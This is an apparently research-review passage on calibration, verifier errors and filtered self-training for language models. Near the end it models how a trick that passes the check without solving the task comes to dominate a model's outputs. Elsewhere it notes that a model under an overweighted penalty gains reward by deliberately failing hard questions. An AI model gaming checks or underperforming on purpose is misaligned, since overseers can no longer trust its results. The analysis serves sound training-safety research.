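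One solution is to penalize wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen threshold. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, so answering beats abstaining on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Another solution is to reward abstentions directly. In the scheme from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), which studied the loss of refusals during reinforcement learning, "I don't know" scores 1 on an unanswerable problem and any substantive answer scores 0. A lab that filters solutions could similarly add unanswerable problems and accept refusals as correct responses to them.

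### Evidence from RLVR

Most experiments on overconfidence concern RLVR, which also learns from failed attempts. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on 30 competition problems. Average confidence, computed from the model's token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of calibration error that counts only overconfident groups rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Token probabilities also rise when a model's wording becomes more predictable, so part of the increase may reflect wording rather than confidence in the answers.

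Ma and colleagues attribute overconfidence to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. If a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a training step that favours right answers also raises its average confidence. In an overconfident model, this moves confidence further above accuracy. However, their derivation of the calibration gradient treats accuracy as fixed, while a successful step also raises accuracy, which narrows the gap. They also state that the best policy for accuracy must put all its probability on one correct solution, but a mix of correct solutions earns the same reward.

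Results on unfamiliar tasks fit the idea that confidence transfers better than skill. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with RLVR and had it state its confidence as a number. Calibration error fell from 34.4 to 31.5 points on eight mathematics benchmarks but rose from 46.9 to 51.5 on eight benchmarks outside mathematics. About two thirds of the rise came from one reasoning benchmark, where accuracy fell from 52.9% to 29.3% and calibration error rose by 24 points. The model's stated confidence on that benchmark had apparently barely changed.

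Tan and colleagues compared reward schemes for three small models that stated their confidence with each answer. Rewarding correctness alone, as RLVR usually does, produced the most overconfidence. That reward is the same whether the model states 10% or 100% confidence, so training did not directly correct overstated confidence. Schemes that penalised false confidence more heavily generally produced less overconfidence, except for one model on one dataset, where many answers were badly formatted.

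RLVR can raise or lower a model's confidence in its wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the average confidence a 3-billion-parameter model stated on questions it got wrong. On a set of trivia questions, the average was 88% without tools, 90% when the model could search the web and 95% after reinforcement learning with search. On competition mathematics, it was 97% without tools, 92% when the model could run code and 87% after reinforcement learning with code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives, since running code can expose a mistake, while search results may be noisy but convincing. The subject matter and training recipes also differed, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

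### Evidence from imitation

Imitation can make a model overconfident even without a correctness filter. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a 1.7-billion-parameter model answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on all its answers, right and wrong, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 multiple-choice test questions hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its confidence became less reliable. They rescaled the original model's confidence to match its accuracy. With the same rescaling, the final model was overconfident by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

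Training on a model's own unfiltered samples should cause no systematic change, because the expected gradient is zero:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Sumit and colleagues found that their training had departed from this ideal in two ways. They had trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer, and their sampling method had excluded unlikely tokens. In a single run that used each answer once and sampled without restriction, the randomness of the model's answers stayed flat over the rounds they measured, but its confidence on multiple-choice questions became too low. Steady randomness therefore did not guarantee calibration. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also often involves repeated passes, so a rise in confidence after such training is not necessarily due to the filter.

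In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers fine-tuned each of five models on 800 of its own correct solutions, written with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. Every model became less accurate on a competition test of 30 problems, with the largest model falling from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the models became less likely to correct themselves. However, the researchers removed the doubt themselves rather than leaving it to the filter for correct answers, and the reported scores measure accuracy, not calibration. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty and may lead to wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. Not all hedging is useful, though, since Li and colleagues improved their student models by removing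 the solutions with the largest share of tentative steps.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) report the strongest result against the idea that imitation causes overconfidence. They took a 4-billion-parameter model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it on several kinds of data, including its own correct solutions to mathematics and trivia questions. This reduced average calibration error on seven tests from 0.163 to 0.034, while training the original model with GRPO on the same tasks reduced it only to 0.135.

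The training data explain much of this. Xie and colleagues included examples in which the model judged its own correct and incorrect solutions, so it learned from cases where the right judgment was "no" as well as cases where it was "yes". For the four classification tests, they trained on the original label for every question they used, whether or not the model would have answered it correctly. None of the confidence scores they measured came from a model trained only on accepted solutions.

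Xie and colleagues argue that fine-tuning calibrates a model when the training data represent the real task, because it fits the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the data. Accepted answers may not be representative, as in the example where A was right for 60% of questions but made up 69% of accepted answers. In their experiment, a model that imitated correct solutions was well calibrated when it also learned from labelled failures. This counts against the claim that filtering inevitably causes overconfidence, but it doesn't show what filtering does without those labels.

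The comparison with GRPO also shows why a binary reward pushes yes-or-no judgements towards certainty even when the data contain failures. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model gets the most reward by always replying "yes", but a model trained to imitate the labels learns to reply "yes" 70% of the time. Xie and colleagues divided each model's trivia answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The GRPO model had an average confidence of 0.01 in a group that was right 44% of the time and 0.96 in a group that was right 67% of the time. In the corresponding groups, the fine-tuned model had an average confidence of 0.46 where it was right 44% of the time and 0.64 where it was right 64% of the time.

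Direct evidence that filtered imitation alone causes overconfidence is very thin. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found rising overconfidence over repeated rounds of three self-improvement methods, but it did not isolate the effect of a correctness filter. Howe's networks became overconfident under selection on hidden factors, but they predicted numbers instead of writing text. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would train one copy of a model on accepted solutions and another on an equally large unfiltered sample, then compare their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, so routine reporting would not fill the gap either.

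### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can train a model to state honest probabilities by using a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The most common choice here is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected score is

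p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the model gets the best expected score by stating q = p. If it has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30 (lower is better). Scoring by the absolute difference would reward exaggeration, because the expected score would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

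Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR, gives each attempt a reward of

z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states its true chance p expects p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model gains by answering as accurately as it can as well as by being honest.

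The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with only the Brier penalty, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

If developers double the penalty, an honest attempt earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model gets more reward by deliberately failing hard questions. On trivia questions with some of the source documents removed, accuracy with the doubled penalty was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% with the correctness-only reward. Some proper scoring rules are unsafe even at normal weight. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, whose penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, would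 not reliably reward correct answers.

Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR was less accurate than GRPO. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, RLCR scored slightly higher than RLVR, and Tan and colleagues found that RLCR's reward and correctness-only rewards led to broadly similar accuracy. The conflict between calibration and accuracy in Ma and colleagues' theory may therefore be avoidable in practice.

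### Using success rates and failures as labels

A single right or wrong outcome is a noisy measure of how confident a model should be. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, each outcome, scored 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.49. The success rate over 50 attempts has the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.07. Labs that sample many attempts per problem can calculate this rate from those attempts if they count the failures.

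Ma and colleagues use group success rates in decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), which has the model state its confidence after its solution. DCPO rewards the solution tokens for correctness and separately rewards the confidence tokens for matching both the group's success rate and the attempt's own outcome. Masks keep each reward from affecting the other's tokens. On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced calibration error from the original model's 0.435 to 0.128.

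Wang and colleagues, who wanted to improve models' stated confidence before reinforcement learning, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence values that a model tries, and they prove that the adjustment to each value is limited by how often the model states it. A model that almost never states 30% confidence therefore learns very slowly when to state it.

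To reduce overconfidence, Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a fine-tuning stage that gives each attempt a confidence target halfway between the problem's success rate and the attempt's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, right attempts get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. Across all attempts, these targets average 0.4, the true success rate, but still distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. The model learns to state its confidence from all attempts but learns reasoning only from right ones, so it can learn lower confidence from failed attempts without learning their mistakes. They also balance the data so that each target value appears equally often.

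The table gives accuracy followed by calibration error in percentage points, averaged over eight benchmarks of each kind.

| Training | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3%; 34.4 | 45.4%; 46.9 |
| RLVR | 64.2%; 31.5 | 43.9%; 51.5 |
| RLCR | 65.3%; 14.5 | 44.0%; 31.2 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5%; 14.2 | 46.4%; 25.5 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2%; 8.6 | 45.7%; 18.2 |

CalibSFT alone made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the other tasks, even though it reduced calibration error. Applying RLCR afterwards more than reversed that decline.

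One of Wang and colleagues' ablations comes closest to measuring what a lab loses by discarding failures. When they trained confidence only on correct attempts, calibration error on mathematics was 17.0 points, compared with 14.2 when they included wrong attempts. Both are far below the original 34.4. But even the correct-only training used targets that reflected how often the model failed. A correct answer to a problem that the model solved 10% of the time had a target of 0.55, whereas an ordinary dataset of accepted solutions would simply label it correct. The ablation therefore probably understates how much a lab loses by discarding failures completely.

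Measuring success rates requires a verifier, and a model's agreement with itself is a poor substitute. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and training on consistency would teach it to be certain of that answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence. One used the consistency of its answers as the target, and the other used the accuracy observed at each level of consistency. The second method's calibration error was 0.27 lower, with no significant difference in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

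## How wrong solutions pass the check and what they cost

A lab's set of accepted solutions, and any success rates it calculates from the same checks, are only as reliable as its verifier. A verifier can accept a wrong solution (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Verifier precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

The share of accepted solutions that are wrong depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on how good the verifier is. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts 95 correct solutions and 45 wrong ones, so 32% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts about 10 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones, so 84% are wrong.

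This is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted solution is correct = odds that any attempt is correct × (share of correct solutions accepted / share of wrong solutions accepted)

The last factor is 95/5 = 19 here, so odds of 1:9 that a solution is correct become 19:9, and odds of 1:99 become 19:99. When the model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, half the accepted solutions are wrong.

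He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, measured the precision of two test suites for competition programming problems by comparing each suite's verdicts with the competitions' official verdicts on the same programs. One suite came from TACO, an existing public collection, and they built the other themselves. The table gives each suite's precision on programs by a 7-billion-parameter model and by GPT-4o.

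| Problem difficulty | TACO tests, 7B model | TACO tests, GPT-4o | New tests, 7B model | New tests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 76% | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 91% | 71% | 94% |
| 4 and above | 18% | 63% | 56% | 82% |

On the hardest problems, the TACO tests had a precision of 63% for GPT-4o's programs and 18% for the other model's. The problems and tests were the same, so the difference must come from the programs, and GPT-4o presumably wrote more correct ones. He et al. also suggest that weaker programmers more often write programs that use a valid method but run too slowly, a flaw that small test cases miss. Precision also falls as problems get harder, which could partly reflect weaker tests for hard problems.

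### How search finds the verifier's mistakes

Each extra attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong solution. If a model cannot solve a problem and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one in N attempts is 1 − 0.99^N. That is 28% for 32 attempts and 92% for 256.

Making more attempts per problem changes which problems enter the training set. It doesn't change the expected proportion of wrong solutions among all those accepted for a given problem, because the right and wrong counts both grow in proportion to the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves 900 problems half the time and 100 never, the check accepts 1% of wrong solutions, and the lab keeps one accepted solution per problem. With 8 attempts per problem, about 8 of the 100 problems the model never solves contribute a wrong solution. With 128 attempts, about 72 do, and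 these problems' share of the training set rises from 1% to 7%.

These figures hold only if every wrong attempt is equally likely to pass, but verifiers' errors often cluster. Suppose a tenth of the unsolvable problems have tests that pass 10% of wrong programs, and the rest have perfect tests. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but 32 attempts produce at least one false positive on 97% of the badly tested problems and on none of the others.

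Retrying until an answer passes does not solve the problem of wrong answers being accepted. The chance that the first accepted answer is correct equals the verifier's precision on that problem, however many attempts came before it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a result by Stroebl and colleagues that false positives limit how well this strategy can perform, regardless of how much compute it uses.

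A related problem affects verifiers that give scores. Suppose 32 solutions are equally good, and a judge's scores are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 32 scores will still be about 21 points too high on average. This is the optimizer's curse, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit of s√(2 ln K) on the average overstatement in the score of the best of K candidates, assuming well-behaved noise of scale s. In that paper's experiments, a single run's score had a noise of 0.023, so the limit was about 0.05 for 10 candidates and 0.06 for 30. Averaging four runs per candidate halves the limit. The limit grows slowly with K, so a noisy score adds more overstatement than a large number of candidates does.

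The bias is worse when a lab also discards candidates that appear harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that truly lowers a system's score by e, measured with normally distributed noise of standard deviation e. Such a change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about 0.5e. The factor 1.53 is Heckman's inverse Mills ratio for a 16% chance of selection.

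Scoring the selected solution again with independent noise gives an unbiased estimate. This works for noisy judges but not for a fixed test suite, which accepts the same wrong program every time.

### What each kind of verifier gets wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct work, while language models acting as judges err mostly by accepting wrong work. The table shows three measurements from these studies. The first two use MATH-500, and the third uses correct solutions mixed with deliberately corrupted ones.

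| Verifier | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The reward model is an exception to the pattern for model-based verifiers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on its type.

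Answer checkers often reject correct answers over trivial differences in form. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran four checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end, caused 93% of the failures. Models don't write such variants as often as they appear in this test, so these figures don't show how much correct work a lab would lose. Xin also found that one checker accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one in 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none when it was smaller.

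A test suite can only reject a program that fails on one of its inputs. In APPS, 60% of the programs that pass the tests are wrong, according to He and colleagues. Singh and colleagues used APPS as one of two collections for ReST-EM, so the programs they accepted probably included many wrong ones. Adding tests can cause correct programs to be rejected. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a language model wrote extra tests to repair weak suites, but 61.9% of the time its tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

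The accuracy of a model judge depends on which model wrote the answer and how hard the problem is. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge with no reference answer that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A lab using this judge would end up with even fewer solutions to hard problems.

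**Right answers with invalid reasoning.** If the goal is sound reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi use this definition but don't report how often such false positives occur, and Chandra and colleagues read only ten right-answer solutions, too few to estimate a rate. False positives are most common where answers are easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its attempts at a four-option question and guesses at random in the rest. It gets the right answer in 32.5% of attempts, and 69% of those right answers are guesses.

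**Proof checkers.** Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. For example, a translator might write a theorem about every whole number that is both above 5 and below 3. No such number exists, so the theorem is trivial to prove, and the proof doesn't solve the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and statements that nobody could prove. In a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

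### A loop that builds games

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the verifier in the training loop to measure how much false positives harm training, which error rates don't show.

In the first task, a model had to write a complete video game project from a one-paragraph description. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 111 example projects and had it write eight candidates for each example's description. The verifier accepted the 73 of 888 candidates that the game engine launched without errors. The researchers kept at most two per description, added the remaining 67 to the original examples and fine-tuned the base model again. They ran three rounds and tested each model on 25 descriptions from genres not in the training data.

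| Model | Candidates that launch | Descriptions with a launching game in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 8.8% | 84% |
| Round 1 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Round 2 | 30.9% | 100% |
| Round 3 | 42.2% | 100% |
| Round 1 with a lenient check | 8.6% | 84% |
| Copies of example projects instead | 5.6% | 84% |

The lenient check only opened and closed the project, ignoring script errors, and it accepted 887 of the 888 candidates. The researchers drew 67 projects from these, 54 of which could not launch cleanly, and training on the 67 erased the whole first-round gain. Adding 67 copies of the original examples made the model worse, so the gain did not come from having more training data. When the researchers repeated the first round with the same number of accepted projects from a later model, the launch rate reached 22.4%. The later model's projects were therefore better training material,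 which helps explain why the gains grew over the rounds.

Coverage rose here instead of falling. All 815 rejected candidates contained errors that stopped the engine from reading a file, so the loop had a basic fault to repair, similar to the formatting faults behind some early gains elsewhere. For every description, the starting model could also produce a game that launched, given enough tries. It had failed 32 times on four of the descriptions, but in 512 new attempts at each, it succeeded between 3 and 23 times.

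A game can launch and still not match its description. A judge that played no part in training counted the games that did both. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 candidates, so the loop improved something the verifier didn't check. But the launch rate rose faster, and dividing the judge's rate by the launch rate suggests that the share of launching games that matched their description fell from about 57% to 34%.

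### The price of a false positive

Zhou and colleagues then measured the effect of precision on introductory programming problems from APPS. Their starting model had 4 billion parameters and solved 20.4% of 470 test problems on the first try. They fine-tuned it on sets of 1,300 programs it had written, varying only the share that passed all the tests.

| Share of programs that pass all tests | Gain in first-try accuracy (points) | Gain if proportional to that share |
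|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

Averaged over 23 training runs at each precision level, the model's gain was almost exactly proportional to precision, the share of accepted solutions that were correct. When half the accepted solutions were wrong, the model gained about half as much as when all were correct. It still improved at 25% precision.

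The next experiment compared the two kinds of verifier error. The researchers sampled 48 programs per problem and built several training sets of 944 programs. Each problem contributed the same number of programs to every set. To simulate false negatives, they hid three quarters of each problem's correct programs and filled one set from the rest. This changed accuracy by −0.03 points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63). To simulate false positives, they replaced a quarter of the correct programs in another set with wrong ones, which changed accuracy by −1.58 points (−2.23 to −0.95).

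A false negative does little harm here because another correct program can replace the rejected one, but a false positive puts a wrong program in the training data. In a follow-up, a model trained on 708 correct programs scored 1.27 points higher than one trained on the same 708 plus 236 wrong ones. The wrong programs therefore made the model worse, besides taking the place of correct ones.

False negatives are nearly harmless only when there are correct programs to spare. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, eight attempts have a 34% chance of yielding a solution to train on, but only a 10% chance if the verifier rejects three quarters of correct solutions. The experiment excluded this loss by keeping the number of programs per problem fixed.

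More search helped only when the verifier was strict. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points when programs had to pass every test. With a looser check that required passing at least half the tests, it added 0.31 points, which is within the noise. The strict check with 8 attempts beat the looser one with 32 by 1.78 points. Both checks run the full test suite, so making the check stricter took less compute than adding attempts.

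These results have two limitations. Zhou and colleagues treated a program as correct if it passed all the APPS tests, but He and colleagues' 60% figure suggests that some of those programs were wrong too. Requiring programs to pass every test is also useful only if the tests are right. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of model-written tests in which relaxing this requirement recovered valuable training data.

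The balance between the two errors changes in reinforcement learning, where a false negative penalises a correct attempt. Zhou and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and flipped a quarter of the verdicts in one direction or the other. Judged by the true verdicts, the model's attempts during training scored 0.696 with a clean verifier, 0.629 with false positives and 0.608 with false negatives. The difference on test problems was too uncertain to show which error is worse. A study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed found the opposite order, with a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

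### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, are more optimistic about imperfect verifiers. They study a classifier that learns to sort examples into two classes from labels written by another model. The labels are wrong with probability p. A verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, they prove that the trained classifier is perfect if p is below

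p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and always wrong if p is above it. For the verifier that accepts 95% of correct work and 5% of wrong work, p* is 0.95. This matches the earlier result that half the accepted set is wrong when the model succeeds 5% of the time. In other words, the classifier learns whichever label holds the majority among the accepted examples.

In this theory, wrong labels do no harm below the threshold, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' experiment every wrong program did some. The amount of data explains part of the difference. With unlimited examples, a simple classifier can average out any minority of errors, but a model that sees only two programs for a problem can't. Feng and colleagues' own simulations with limited data show gradual changes, and with one weak verifier, about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than a larger number.

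The type of error probably matters too. With only two classes, each example has only one possible wrong label. In open-ended tasks, wrong answers can vary widely, so the correct answer may still be the most common one even when fewer than half of the answers are correct. That protection is lost if the verifier keeps accepting the same wrong answer.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that predicts eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. The first model was accurate to within 1% on 20.2% of matrices. At least one of its 50 most probable predictions was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the one it ranked highest was that accurate for only 19.2%. A second model trained on 10 million unchecked predictions did worse than the first. When a perfect verifier selected the training predictions, accuracy nearly doubled. When the verifier kept all the correct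 predictions and some of the wrong ones, the second model overtook the first once p* exceeded about 0.65, which allows the verifier to keep up to about half of the wrong predictions.

A better model is not always a better verifier. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, Feng and colleagues kept the summaries that a given model found most predictable and trained on them. Training on Llama-3's selection worked about as well as training on a random one, even though Llama-3 writes better summaries. Training on Llama-2's own selection produced a model that beat the original. They suggest that Llama-2 selected examples that were easy for it to learn, and the new model also saw articles that the original had not trained on.

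### Rewards from a leaky test suite

Zhang tested a weak verifier that people use in practice. MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and a later project added about a hundred more to each. Zhang trained two sets of 1.5-billion-parameter models with GRPO on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one set using the original tests and the other using the additional ones. Zhang registered the main comparison and its pass mark before running it, which rules out choosing a flattering analysis afterwards.

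The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stricter tests, but the extra reward did not reflect any measured difference in ability. On held-out tasks, which Zhang scored with the additional tests, the models trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74).

The false positives were already present before training, when Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and recorded how often programs that passed the original tests failed the new ones. That rate predicted which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on clean tasks. Untrained models made the same mistakes on most of the worst tasks. The share of false positives did not grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 steps in two other model families.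 Training apparently selected mistakes the models were already making rather than teaching them to look for weak tests, which sometimes happens in other settings.

Zhang audited all 2,821 of these false positives and confirmed that 47.6% of the programs were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faulty additional tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits.

The small effect on held-out tasks is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' findings. At most about 15% of the rewarded programs were false positives, so about 7% were truly wrong. Both sets of models improved by only about two points on the held-out tasks. If the benefit of training is proportional to precision, a 7% error rate would reduce the gain by about 0.15 points, which is too little for five runs per test suite to detect. This comparison is rough because the proportional rule comes from fine-tuning, while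 Zhang used reinforcement learning. The true gap in Zhang's experiment could also be as large as 0.75 points, which would be over a third of the gain.

He et al. found a clearer effect in a single comparison on harder competition problems. Reinforcement learning with the TACO tests lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's first-try accuracy from 38.5% to 37.0%, while training with their own stricter tests raised it to 39.4%. Pass@10 rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with the TACO tests and to 64.8% with the stricter ones. They also fine-tuned the model on 5,000 of its own programs. Training on programs that passed the stricter tests raised Pass@10 to 60.0%, and training on programs that failed them lowered it to 54.9%. First-try accuracy fell in both cases, to 36.0% with the passing programs and 34.0% with the failing ones. The benchmark had only 105 problems, so the smaller differences may be noise.

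### Why repeated filtering keeps the errors it cannot see

Whether repeated rounds correct a verifier's mistakes depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose the earlier verifier, which accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, is used on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, and that after each round the model imitates its accepted solutions perfectly.

If the verifier's verdict on the same solution varies randomly between rounds, each round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 19. If the verdict is always the same, the first round produces Dymetman's filtered model, and later rounds don't change it.

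| | Random errors: truly correct | Random errors: accepted | Fixed errors: truly correct | Fixed errors: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| After round 1 | 16% | 19% | 16% | 100% |
| After round 2 | 78% | 76% | 16% | 100% |
| After round 3 | 99% | 94% | 16% | 100% |

With fixed errors, the model is right at most 16% of the time. The filter increased the share of errors it could not detect by the same factor as the share of correct solutions, because both pass the check.

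Experiments with reinforcement learning show a similar contrast. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. When researchers instead took wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references increased, with an average loss of 9.8 points when every reference was wrong.

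*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Small models answered mathematics questions, and a larger model judged their answers without access to the correct ones. The same judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more convincing. A verifier that is adequate in the first round of training may therefore become less adequate as the model improves.

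A stronger judge reduced the blind spot from 42% to between 5% and 9% on harder problems. One of the strong judges did this partly by being too strict, rejecting 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues studied systems that call a more expensive model whenever the judge rejects an answer, so these false negatives cancelled the savings. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a false negative usually only means drawing another sample, so a strict judge is more worthwhile there.

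A lab that measures progress with the same verifier will not notice the errors that remain. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's corrections to answers the judge had rejected. The error rate of the whole system stayed near 3% when measured by the judge, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against reference answers. The training made the small model worse, which could not be seen from the judge's figures. This was a single run, and the model did not train on its own accepted answers, but the gap is far larger than chance would explain.

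Because the real training loop failed, Rajput and colleagues simulated one that works. A simple classifier sorted inputs into ten classes, and the verifier accepted every answer to inputs in one fixed region. Without training, 33.4% of the system's final answers were wrong. Training only on corrections to rejected answers reduced this to 24.9%. Training on accepted answers as well, as self-training does, reduced it only to 29.6%, because the model also learned from the mistakes the verifier had missed. With a perfect verifier, the final answers had no errors.

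Both loops removed some invisible errors, which the verifier never flagged, because fixing the visible ones improved the classifier in general. Rajput and colleagues had expected that self-training might make the system worse than no training, but it did not in the simulation. How much fixing visible errors also reduces invisible ones in a language model is unknown.

Combining verifiers with different blind spots can expose more errors. In the simulation, using four verifiers with independent blind spots reduced the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of the answers against the truth and training on the mistakes found reduced it only to 22%. Real judges are much less independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges made such similar mistakes that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

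## How models learn to satisfy the check instead of the task

A flaw in a verifier does more damage when a model can learn to exploit it. If some behaviour gets wrong answers accepted, the filter keeps the attempts that contain it, the model learns to imitate them, and the next accepted set contains more of that behaviour.

Suppose a model uses a trick in 1% of its attempts, and the trick always passes the check but never solves the problem. The model's other attempts pass 25% of the time, and all of those passes are correct. Suppose also that every round uses new problems and the pass rates stay the same. Exact success conditioning then multiplies the odds of the trick by the ratio of the two pass rates, 100/25 = 4, in each round.

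| | Attempts using the trick | Accepted | Truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 26% | 25% |
| After round 1 | 4% | 28% | 24% |
| After round 2 | 14% | 35% | 22% |
| After round 3 | 39% | 54% | 15% |
| After round 4 | 72% | 79% | 7% |
| After round 5 | 91% | 93% | 2% |

The first round looks healthy, because the acceptance rate rises by two points while the true success rate falls by less than one.

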